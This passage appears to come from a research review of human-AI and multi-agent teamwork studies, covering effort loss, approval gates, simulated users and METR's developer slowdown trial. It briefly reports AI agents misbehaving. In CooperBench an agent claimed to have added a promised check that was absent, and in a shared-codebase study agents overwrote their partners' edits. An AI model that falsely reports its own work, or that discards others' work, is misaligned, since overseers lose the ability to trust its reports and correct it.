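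The rise from 0.13 to 0.75 exaggerates the benefit of slowing down, because the benchmark also fell. Two AI players far outperformed two people at native speed but only matched them when slowed. Roessling and colleagues conclude that matching the speeds did not improve the teams' overall performance, though it did change how they divided the work. At native speed, the human did more of every kind of action than the AI did. At human speed, the AI placed more of the onions, and the humans concentrated on filling and delivering the bowls.

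The change in the division of labour probably comes from timing, since the program's policy stayed the same. However, the researchers recruited people for the two speeds as separate studies, so differences between the groups may have contributed. The program had also practised only with partners as fast as itself, and one trained with partners of many speeds might lose much less performance when paired with a slow one. Slowing an AI down to suit a person would still sacrifice some performance. Across both studies, the team that was best at delivering soup consisted of two fast AI players and no person.

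### Talk among the people in a mixed team

An AI member can also change how the people on a team deal with each other. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, ran two randomised experiments on this. Exposure to AI affected the language people shared, what they paid attention to, their common understanding of the task and how close they felt to each other. These effects appeared across different tasks and with AIs of different quality. A study that records only exchanges between a person and the AI would miss them.

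The AI may also take up a large share of the conversation. Graffius (2026) observes in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* that companies increasingly market conversational AI as a teammate, which encourages people to treat it as an active participant. The study Graffius discusses examines how an AI member changes the way people in small teams talk to each other when they make decisions. An AI that talked a lot but added little new information would leave the others less time to mention facts that only one of them knows, the kind that groups in the Stasser and Titus experiment often failed to use.

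Adding an AI teammate doesn't always increase the total amount of talk. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) reports that the AI member, which controlled a craft's thrust, spoke more often and for longer than its human teammates. But all-human teams communicated more than mixed ones, especially as the task got harder. The paper suggests that communicating less may have contributed to the mixed teams' lower performance. In the advertising experiment, by contrast, people wrote more to an agent than to another person. One likely reason is that the agent kept asking questions. Message counts alone can't show which amount was better, because a team can do worse by talking too little about a changing situation or too much about a headline.

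### Missing arms and short tasks

Which losses an experiment can isolate depends on its arms. The next table shows what each of the four main experiments included.

| Experiment | One person | Two people | One person with AI | Two people with AI | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ju and Aral | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Farach and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | No |
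| Roessling and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the cooking game has an AI-only arm, and it uses the simplest AI. The Gap experiment isolates the loss caused by a procedure most directly because both groups had the same people and tools, although the problem of morning and afternoon remains. The Procter & Gamble experiment can show how much less a colleague contributes when AI is present, but not whether the pair lost time to coordination, lost motivation or had little left to add.

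Ingham and colleagues used pseudo-groups to separate coordination loss from motivation loss, but none of the four experiments does this. People who edited 73% less text when working with an agent may have delegated sensibly or stopped trying, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of edits.

Short tasks also exaggerate losses that occur only once. A protocol that takes 15 minutes to learn uses up half of a 30-minute task but only 1% of a 25-hour project. Strangers also have to work out each other's strengths, while colleagues of five years already know whom to ask. Both effects make teamwork look worse than it would be in a settled team.

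Other kinds of coordination overhead hardly appear in a short task. In the advertising experiment, neither the human nor the AI partners had worked for the think tank, so the agent was not at a disadvantage for lacking context from earlier meetings. Nobody had to maintain the ads, explain them to a new colleague or repair a working relationship after a bad mistake. The three-member teams in *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026), some of which included an AI member, had only 20 minutes together.

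Few experiments follow teams over several weeks. In *Out of sync* (2026), 17 student teams worked with the same AI teammate, Alex Ivy, in weekly sessions for five weeks. Each session involved about ten minutes of chat, for a total of less than an hour. Every team had the AI, and the researchers varied only whether it played a cognitive or a supportive role, so the design can show how the two roles compare over time. To find out whether the disadvantages of having an AI member shrink with practice, researchers would also have to follow all-human teams over the same weeks.

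## Experiments on human effort beside a machine

To test whether people make less effort beside a machine, researchers give them the same work with and without a machine partner and measure how carefully they do it. This follows the logic of the pseudo-group experiments.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), asked 44 students to search images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The software blurred each image except for a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so it could record how much of each board the student uncovered and for how long. Half of the students worked alone. The others double-checked boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected, marking the defects it found in red. The robot only imitated an inspection, and the researchers had chosen the marks.

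Everyone saw the same 320 images, containing 96 defects, over about 90 minutes. The robot's marks covered every defect in the first three quarters, but five defects in the last quarter had no mark. The 20 students in the robot group whose results counted found an average of 3.3 of those five, while the 22 who worked alone found 4.2.

Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each board, took about the same time, and rated their own effort and responsibility similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered. They call this looking but not seeing, and compare it to a study in which pilots looked at the autopilot's mode display without noticing that the mode was wrong for the situation.

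The evidence for this is thin. The sample was big enough to detect only large differences between the groups, so a moderate drop in search time could have gone unnoticed. The statistical tests of time and area also left out the last quarter, the only one in which the robot missed anything. The published p-value for the missed defects, 0.029, appears to come from a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07.

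The students with the robot may also have missed more defects for reasons other than low effort. They had little practice at finding unmarked defects, while the others had been finding them from the start. Unmarked defects were very rare for them, and people tend to miss rare targets even when they are trying.

The loss was small compared with what the robot contributed. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If the students kept those marks, each human-robot team found about 94, which is synergy because it exceeds both the robot's 91 and the 77 found by a student alone. If the students had been as attentive as those working alone, the team would have found about 95.

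### Recruiters with better and worse advice

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the applicant's mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew which judgments were right. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

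He randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three AI systems, and told them roughly how accurate their system was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, including eight with the AI's advice, and then judged 32 without feedback. The table gives the results for those 32, calculated from the paper's estimates.

| AI advice | AI alone | Recruiters | Seconds per application |
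|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Stronger AI | 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the stronger AI were less accurate than those with the weaker one. This conclusion rests on a ten-point score that also counts recruiters' confidence. The weaker-AI group scored 7.4 and the stronger-AI group 7.2 (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more adjustments). The difference in the share of correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52).

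Recruiters with the stronger AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the weaker AI spent ten seconds longer. These times don't show that good AI made people lazy, either.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the stronger AI would have scored 85% alone, but recruiters using it scored 74%. They overruled it in about 26% of cases. These figures imply that in every 100 applications they corrected about eight of its errors and replaced about 18 of its right answers with wrong ones. This estimate is rough, because the same calculation for the weaker AI gives an implausibly high rate of correction. Even recruiters with the perfect AI, who had read that it was right more than 99% of the time, overruled it in 15% of cases, so on this task recruiters would have done better to rely less on their own judgement.

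Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two imperfect systems differed in several ways. One was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other to have performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The recruiters may have reacted to the wording rather than the accuracy. He expects the difference in time to replicate better than the difference in accuracy.

### Three explanations for lower effort

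People may try less hard beside a machine for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Explanation | Why effort falls | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Social loafing | Nobody can see my share of the work | Showing who did what |
| Rational reliance | The machine is usually right, so checking pays little | Rewarding people for errors found, or making checks cheaper |
| Automation complacency | Attention drifts while I monitor a reliable machine | Shorter spells of monitoring, or interruptions |

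In Dell'Acqua's model, recruiters rely on an AI when doing so is rational. In a simplified version, checking an application always reveals the right answer but takes effort that offsets a fifth of the value of a right answer. If the AI is right 75% of the time, checking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 to the recruiter and following the AI is worth 0.75, so the recruiter checks and is always right. If the AI is right 85% of the time, following it is worth 0.85, so the recruiter stops checking. The recruiter is better off, but accuracy falls from 100% to 85%, which hurts the employer. Real checks are much less reliable, so the fall would be smaller or might not occur.

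An online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that people rely on AI rationally, saving effort mostly where checking is least likely to help. Participants judged whether statements were true, with or without an AI's estimate of the probability. Seeing the estimate cut the time they spent by about seven seconds when it was 75% or higher, but by only one second when it was inconclusive.

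This did little harm to participants' own judgement, and the AI's help raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. The AI alone would have scored about 73.3%. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the avoidable errors to people's overconfidence in their own judgement. They also cite Dell'Acqua as finding that more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40%, but that reduction is relative to a weaker AI, not to no AI.

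Complacency fits the circuit-board experiment better, because the students with the robot took just as long as the others. If they had decided that checking was pointless, they should have finished sooner. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the problem gets worse over time, because overseeing a machine weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

Social loafing in the strict sense is harder to find. Dell'Acqua scored and paid each recruiter individually, so working with an AI could not conceal a recruiter's lack of effort. People may also feel more responsible when their teammate is a machine. In the first of four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people considered a case of discrimination in bank lending. They rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 when their teammate was an AI and 40.8 when it was a human.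 The difference is small and concerns felt responsibility rather than effort, but it is the opposite of what social loafing would lead us to expect.

### Language models and coding agents

Direct tests of loafing beside conversational AI have given mixed results. In an experiment by Siemon (2021), people with an AI teammate did not clearly differ from other participants in reported effort, but they wrote shorter and less detailed contributions. *Idle Minds* (2025), a series of experiments from the Stevens Institute of Technology, found that the effect of AI on loafing depended on how strongly people perceived the AI's presence and how confident they were in their own knowledge. This makes a general loafing effect unlikely.

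How prominently an AI appears on the screen may also affect effort. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people held discussions with an AI agent placed at the "roundtable" with them, at the edge of the discussion, or in a separate space. Participants with strong preferences reported less loafing when the agent was at the roundtable than in the other two positions. Their more flexible partners reported no difference. The result is borderline, since the published test statistic corresponds to a p-value of 0.056 rather than the 0.046 printed beside it.

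In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the researchers planted a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, yet they caught only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

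Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went to repairing the code, so the difference overstates how much more they checked. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners caught 17%, so some misses reflect limited skill rather than limited effort. No participants wrote the programs without the agent, so the experiment can't show that the agent made people less careful.

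Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular AI users, whose accounts suggest that reliance and complacency can occur in the same kind of work. Some deliberately skipped checks on unimportant tasks. Another said that when very busy, they might not notice they had stopped thinking.

### When people try harder

People can also work harder in a group than alone because they care about the result and expect a partner to do badly. This is called social compensation. Kipling Williams and Steven Karau demonstrated it in 1991 with tasks such as listing uses for a pair of scissors. A confederate sometimes said he didn't plan to work hard, and participants who thought the task was important worked harder to make up for him.

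Dell'Acqua's weaker AI may have had the same effect. The recruiters who used it knew that it made mistakes, had money at stake, and spent 50% more time on each application than recruiters without AI. Rational reliance can't explain the extra time, because in Dell'Acqua's model people make the most effort when they have no useful advice. But the recruiters barely opened more sections of each application, so they may have needed the time to reconcile doubtful advice with their own opinion. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing people the same advice and varying only whether the AI's mistakes would count against the team.

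The Köhler effect occurs when a weaker member of a group works harder to avoid holding the others back. It is named after Otto Köhler, who studied members of a Berlin rowing club lifting weights in the 1920s. It is strongest on conjunctive tasks, where the weakest member determines the group's result. In 2014, Deborah Feltz and colleagues reported that people held a plank exercise for longer beside a stronger computer-generated partner than alone, though a human partner helped more. This is some evidence that a machine can produce the effect, but only in physical exercise. A person reviewing an agent's work is rarely in the same position, because the agent does not have to stop when the reviewer gets tired.

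### Restoring lost effort

Making each person's contribution identifiable is the standard remedy for social loafing. This is easy in mixed teams, where software can log who wrote or approved each change. But it will do little for people whose attention has drifted or who have good reason to trust the machine. Adding another reviewer may even backfire. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first checker made almost no errors, the second checked less and less, and missed more defects than people checking alone.

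Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, tested explanations and an outside human approver. They use "algorithmic loafing" for following a machine's recommendations without thinking them through, and tried to induce it in experiments with 239 people by showing them a series of correct recommendations in a criminal-justice task. People induced to loaf did poorly when the machine erred, while those who saw explanations alone were better at overruling it. But in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people accepted an AI's answers more often when they had a language model's explanation to help them judge.

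Another remedy is to make people judge a case before they see the AI's answer. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), earlier experiments found that this reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. For the circuit boards, it might have added little effort, because students with the robot already spent as long searching as students alone. It is less practical when an agent writes a whole program, because a programmer who wrote the program first would not need the agent. The programmer could instead write down a few difficult inputs and the correct results before reading the agent's code.

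Planted errors work against both rational reliance and complacency. If an agent is wrong in 1% of cases and a manager plants errors in another 4%, a reviewer has five times as many errors to find. The manager can remove any planted errors that the reviewer misses, so planting errors is a better way to keep people alert than using a weaker AI.

The effect may wear off quickly, though. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants also met defects that visibly failed the automatic checks. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after one correct task in between. These are small numbers from tasks of varying difficulty, but they suggest that planting one error a month would achieve little. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), which models how people check an assistant's work, suggests the more direct approach of designing the task so that nobody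 can complete it without checking. The theory predicts that people will then check no matter how reliable the assistant seems.

Feedback also looks promising, as it did in the pooled studies. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects participants caught rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement. Participants' average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5, so a manager could not have used it to tell which programs needed rechecking.

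## Simulated teams and tests of agents as collaborators

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so most compare only a few ways of working. Some researchers therefore replace the people with language models instructed to act as human collaborators. A simulated person can repeat a task many times without tiring or remembering the last attempt, and researchers can change one feature of a team while holding the rest constant. The method works only if simulated people behave enough like real ones.

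### Simulated specialists

Kotalwar and colleagues compared 13 team arrangements in Collaborative Gym. Each arrangement did the same 38 archaeology tasks three times, for 1,482 sessions in all. In each task, an AI agent used tables of measurements by century to answer a question such as when copper first peaked, working alone or with one or two simulated specialists. The specialists were a data specialist, told to focus on choosing the right columns and checking the numbers, and a researcher, told to focus on reading the question precisely and judging the evidence.

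The agent scored 0.71 out of 1 alone, 0.69 with the data specialist, 0.68 with the researcher and 0.63 with both. Not counting messages, the three-member team took 7.6 actions per session, compared with 5.6 for the lone agent. It also sent 6.1 messages, compared with 3.5 for the two-member teams. The three-member team covered about as much of the necessary reasoning as the lone agent, but the evidence in its logs supported its final answers less well (0.19 compared with 0.28). The drop in score therefore seems to have occurred between finding the evidence and writing the answer.

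In one session on the copper question, the data specialist asked for broader evidence and for a check that the answer matched the question. The agent was not required to act on either request. It searched a smoothed version of the data for peaks and submitted the ninth century BCE, but the correct answer was the 35th century BCE. In another session, the agent misapplied a collaborator's suggestion about timing and wrote the result into the answer before anyone checked it.

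Kotalwar and colleagues then gave teams two aids. Before starting, members wrote a shared record of who knew what, who was responsible for what, and what evidence the answer needed. They also set up approval gates, choosing which actions needed approval and from whom. With both aids, the three-member team's score rose by 0.13, to 0.76. Two partial versions included one aid each.

| Structure | With data specialist | With researcher | With both |
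|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Shared memory only | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Preassigned gates only | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Shared memory and gates chosen by the team | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

In the three-member team, shared memory and gates worked better together than either did alone. Shared memory led members to talk more and share the lead more evenly, but the score fell in the team with only the researcher. Answers were better supported in teams with gates. Besides lacking shared memory, the gates-only version differed from the full version in that Kotalwar and colleagues chose the approvers themselves. With one specialist, preassigned gates did about as well as the full version and needed about half as many messages.

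The standard errors of these scores are 0.05 to 0.07, so the drop from 0.71 to 0.63 could be due to chance. So could the full structure's lead of 0.05 over the lone agent, which took 18 messages per session to achieve. The rise of 0.13 is more convincing but not conclusive.

All the members also ran on the same model, DeepSeek V3.2. The specialists' instructions mostly told them what to look out for, so they probably knew little that the agent did not. Some of the benefit of the gates may therefore come simply from checking the answer a second time. A lone agent with a checklist might have done as well, but that was not one of the 13 arrangements.

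### Interruptions and targeted advice

Gates work only if the agent asks at the right moments and gets useful answers. In the experiment by Emami and colleagues, forcing an agent to ask before every action lowered its score from 0.39 to 0.24. The agent ran on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. When the researchers encouraged it to ask the user questions but didn't require it to, it asked only one across all ten research projects. It tended to make its own assumptions instead, even when it couldn't get a resource it needed.

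About 71% of the forced questions were requests for the user to assess the agent's work, and only 4% were requests for a correction. Because the automatic replies contained no advice, the experiment measures only the loss in score from interruption. With about nine questions per project, a real user's answers would have had to raise the score by an average of about 0.016 each to make up that loss.

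In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested their system, which takes a research idea through 23 stages to a written paper. They varied which stages received human input. They ran the system on ten topics, mostly in machine learning, and scored the papers from 1 to 10.

| Where input came | Stages with input | Valid papers out of 10 | Average score of valid papers | Papers scoring 5 or more |
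|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Early stages only | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Late stages only | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Three fixed gates | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Six targeted stages | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Ends of phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted input works better than either full automation or oversight at every stage. The version with oversight at every stage received the same guidance at the six targeted stages and mostly bare approvals at the others. They argue that these approvals added noise without information. That would fit the experiment by Emami and colleagues, in which empty replies did damage.

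The evidence that targeted input beats step-by-step input is weak, though. Targeted input produced seven good papers out of eight valid ones and step-by-step input produced five out of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a failed run counts as zero, the average scores are 5.8 and 5.2. The saving in human work is also unclear, because the paper gives the number of interventions as 6 and 23 in one place and 19 and 29 in another.

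Luck matters a lot in such long runs. When Liu and colleagues ran the fully automatic version three times per topic and kept the best paper, the average score rose from 4.03 to 5.62, higher than a single run with input at every stage. But only three of those ten papers scored 5 or more.

The researchers had also scripted the human input in advance. On one topic, the automatic run compared eight methods and got identical results, which made the comparison worthless. The scripted guidance included an instruction to check that the methods gave different results. A live researcher might not have thought of that at the right moment. The experiment therefore tests how much well-aimed advice can help when someone supplies it.

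### How well simulated people stand in for real ones

According to Kotalwar and colleagues, Collaborative Gym found that its simulated collaborators reproduced key patterns in real people's behaviour. Later, larger comparisons have been less encouraging.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated users dealing with the same AI agent. They combined six measures, including how users share information, react to errors and rate the agent, into an index out of 100. Different groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. Simulated customers gave complete information early, seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, and rated it too highly. This made the agent look more successful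 than it was with real people.

The best simulator was DeepSeek V3.1, which is closely related to the model that Kotalwar and colleagues used, so their choice was reasonable. Researchers can't assume that newer models will close the gap, because more capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

The choice of simulator can also change the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real users in four countries, simulated users made the agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were least realistic as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

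Simulations may even mislead researchers about which factors matter. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment in 2,000 simulated conversations and with 290 real people. Participants negotiated a job offer with an AI or dealt with one that had a motive to hide information. The user's personality had a strong influence in the simulations, but with real people the AI's characteristics mattered much more, especially whether it revealed its reasoning. The sample may explain part of this difference. The simulations had equal numbers of agreeable and disagreeable users, but 265 of the 290 real people were agreeable, so the human study could hardly detect an effect of that trait.

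These studies all paired one user with one AI. *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (2026) notes that most validation work has this limit. With groups, a simulation might also get the overall result right for the wrong reasons. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports such a mismatch between how language models cooperate as a group and how they behave individually. The largest effects in the archaeology study come from three-member teams, where there is the least evidence that simulated people are realistic.

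Simulations of mixed teams probably exaggerate the benefit of approval gates and shared records. A simulated approver has no other work and answers as soon as the agent asks, while a real one may take an hour or approve the request unread. A simulated colleague also doesn't get annoyed by eighteen messages. Simulations may also underrate people, because a real archaeologist could know things that the model does not. And they can't measure motivation loss, since a simulated person's effort depends on the model and its instructions rather than on tiredness or resentment.

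Simulated people are therefore useful for finding ways a team can fail and for choosing which arrangements to test with real people, as Kotalwar and colleagues propose. A gain of 0.13 in a simulation is a reason to run the experiment with people, but a manager can't use it to predict the gain in an office.

### Two coding agents on one program

Other studies test agents as collaborators without simulating people. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks, each with two features to add to the same program. Each agent built one feature in its own copy. The agents could message each other but could not see each other's code. A pair succeeded only if both features worked after software merged the two copies.

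Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that fall would be expected in any conjunctive task, because every agent has to succeed. If each agent had one feature to build and succeeded independently, the two-agent result would predict 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual results were lower, which suggests that coordination also got harder.

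The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced clashing edits but did not clearly raise the success rate. Agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In 50 failed sessions that the researchers read closely, the most common cause of failure (42%) was an agent ignoring what its partner had clearly said it was doing. In another 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One agent reported adding a check it had promised, but the check was missing from the merged program.

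Khatua and colleagues contrast these results with human teams, which they say usually gain from extra members. But they didn't test any human pairs, and programmers who couldn't see each other's code would probably struggle too.

The gap has narrowed in some later tests. In May 2026, the project's website published results for GPT-5.5 (CooperBench, 2026). One agent succeeded on 56% of tasks and two agents with a shared code history on 51%. Two agents with a leader, a task list and shared notes reached 61%. Both the model and the tools had changed since January, so these figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

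The leader improved accuracy but did not save time. The median task took 4 minutes 23 seconds with a leader and 3 minutes 50 seconds with one agent, partly because the leader spent about two minutes merging and testing the code after its partner had finished. It also spent time reminding its partner to mark items as done. Removing the rules that required this made the team slightly faster and no less accurate. But when the shared notes were removed in a smaller test, successes fell from 31 out of 50 to 15 out of 46.

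*Relic* (2026) reports a similar recovery without a permanent leader. On 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, one agent succeeded on 26, two ordinary partners on 13, and two partners using Relic's form of organisation on 28. The organised pair thus recovered the loss but completed only two more tasks than one agent. Stronger models may also cope better with larger teams. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning by agents that act in a physical setting, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but the strongest models' results changed comparatively little.

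Newer models still perform much worse together when nobody organises them. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when two people each ask their own agent to change the same program. Some requests were complementary, so the two pieces of new code had to work together. Others conflicted. For example, one person wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, another wants it in descending order, and both changes affect the same line. One program could satisfy both requests, but merging two separate solutions would not. The table gives success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 and the amount of text processed on conflicting requests, relative to one agent.

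| Arrangement | Conflicting requests | Complementary requests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Second agent continues from the first one's code | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Two agents at once, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

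The 16% success rate shows how large the loss can be when nobody brings the two requests together, but it doesn't apply to parallel work in general, because the researchers picked requests that were likely to clash. Across the arrangements where agents worked at once, each agent's code passed its own tests in 58% of the failures on conflicting requests, so each person could have believed that the work was finished.

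Giving both agents both requests recovered most of the loss but cost 2.7 times as much as using one agent, probably because each agent then worked on the whole problem. Taking turns was much cheaper, but the second agent had to wait, and a queue of a hundred agents would be impractical. Taking turns also created a new problem, because the second agent sometimes overwrote the first one's work. Letting it see the history of earlier edits raised the rate of overwriting from 15% to 30% of handovers. Agents often mistook their partner's edits for failed attempts at their own task and replaced them.

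## Timed trials of developers and researchers

The coding agents in those tests had no person to brief them or check their work. METR has run three trials in which people did both, and measured how long the work took. AI slowed people down in the first trial.

### Slower with AI in early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real bugs to fix and features to add, and these tasks took two hours on average. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

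When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer than tasks where it wasn't, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw gap was 34%, but the coin flips had assigned slightly harder tasks to the AI condition. The 19% estimate corrects for this using forecasts developers made before the flip.

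The 19% slowdown is the effect of being allowed to use AI rather than of using it. Developers never prompted a model in about 16% of the recorded tasks where AI was allowed. If permission did not change how long those tasks took, the slowdown on the others was about 23%.

Developers may have taken longer with AI because they did more work on each task. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they had AI, but this difference could be due to chance, and longer code doesn't necessarily do more. Developers who said AI had made their tasks grow were also slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what you would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

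Another common explanation is that the developers hadn't learned to use Cursor. Becker and colleagues found no improvement over the first 50 hours of use. They had data beyond 50 hours from only one developer, who was faster with AI. After publication, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, reported having over 100 hours of experience before the trial. Including both developers changes the estimated speedup for experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero.

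The trial covered only one kind of programmer and project. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeat trials might find if the effect of AI varied between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. The 95% range runs from 55% less time per task to 193% more. The trial is therefore good evidence about experts working on code they know well, but weak evidence about anyone else, even with the same models.

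### Where the time went

The developers recorded their screens, and the researchers labelled the developers' activity at intervals of about ten seconds. After discarding faulty recordings, the researchers had 84 hours of video from 74 tasks, 44 of them with AI allowed. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, about 4% waiting for the AI, and some writing prompts. They were also idle somewhat more often.

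Prompting the AI, waiting for it, and reading its output are communication overhead. Cleaning up the output is closer to a coordination loss, because the developer is making it fit the rest of the program. Idle time is harder to classify. One developer said he spent time on Twitter while the AI worked, so some idle time may actually be waiting, and some may be lower effort.

If these shares are typical and a task takes 119 minutes with AI instead of 100, reviewing and cleaning up take about 11 minutes and waiting about five, which is most of the extra 19. But AI presumably saved some time too, so the new activities probably took more than 19 minutes in total. If it saved ten minutes of coding and searching, they took 29 minutes, 13 of which went on something other than review and waiting.

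Much of this effort produced nothing. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and often had to read or test a suggestion before they could reject it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and solved it without AI. Every developer reported having to modify the code they accepted, and 56% said they often made major changes.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of information that the developers knew but had never written down. One developer said that the model lacked the context that a particular line had to stay for compatibility with older versions, and that this kind of context was very hard to supply. Another said that AI behaved like a new contributor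 to the project. That resembles Brooks's explanation of why new members delay a late project, except that the AI didn't retain what it had learned from one task to the next unless someone wrote it down.

The fifth cause is over-optimism. Developers could stop using the AI at any time, so a developer who always chose the faster method should have lost almost no time by having the option. In Steiner's terms, a developer with optional AI has at least the same potential productivity as when working alone. If the work was equally good, the whole 19% slowdown is therefore process loss, and the true loss is larger if better use of the AI would have saved time.

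Developers might have saved time by letting an agent work alone first and then finishing what it produced. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents running alone on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often build the core of a task in several of these projects, but left out documentation, tests or required formatting. The developers would still have had to understand code that they hadn't written.

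The trial can't show how much of the loss came from poor coordination and how much from reduced effort. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems. If developers accepted slower work because it was easier, some of the loss was a choice, and 69% of them kept using Cursor after the trial.

### Felt speed and measured speed

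On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. After the trial, they believed they had needed 80, but they had actually needed about 119. Outside experts also underestimated the time. Economists predicted 61 minutes and machine-learning researchers predicted 62.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They could tell a long task from a short one but were wrong about how AI would affect the time tasks took. One likely reason is that nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so developers never get to compare the two times. Work may also seem faster when it feels easier.

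This error helps the loss persist. A developer who notices that a colleague is slowing them down can stop asking for help, but these developers thought they were saving time.

People can also report large gains without misjudging anything, because AI changes which tasks they take on. METR distinguishes AI's effect on old tasks, on new tasks and on the value of the work, and shows that the three can differ substantially. Suppose a programmer uses AI to build in one hour a chart that would have taken her ten hours by hand. She never thought the chart was worth ten hours, and it may be worth only two hours of her usual work. In that case, AI made her ten times as fast at building the chart but only doubled the value of her work for that hour.

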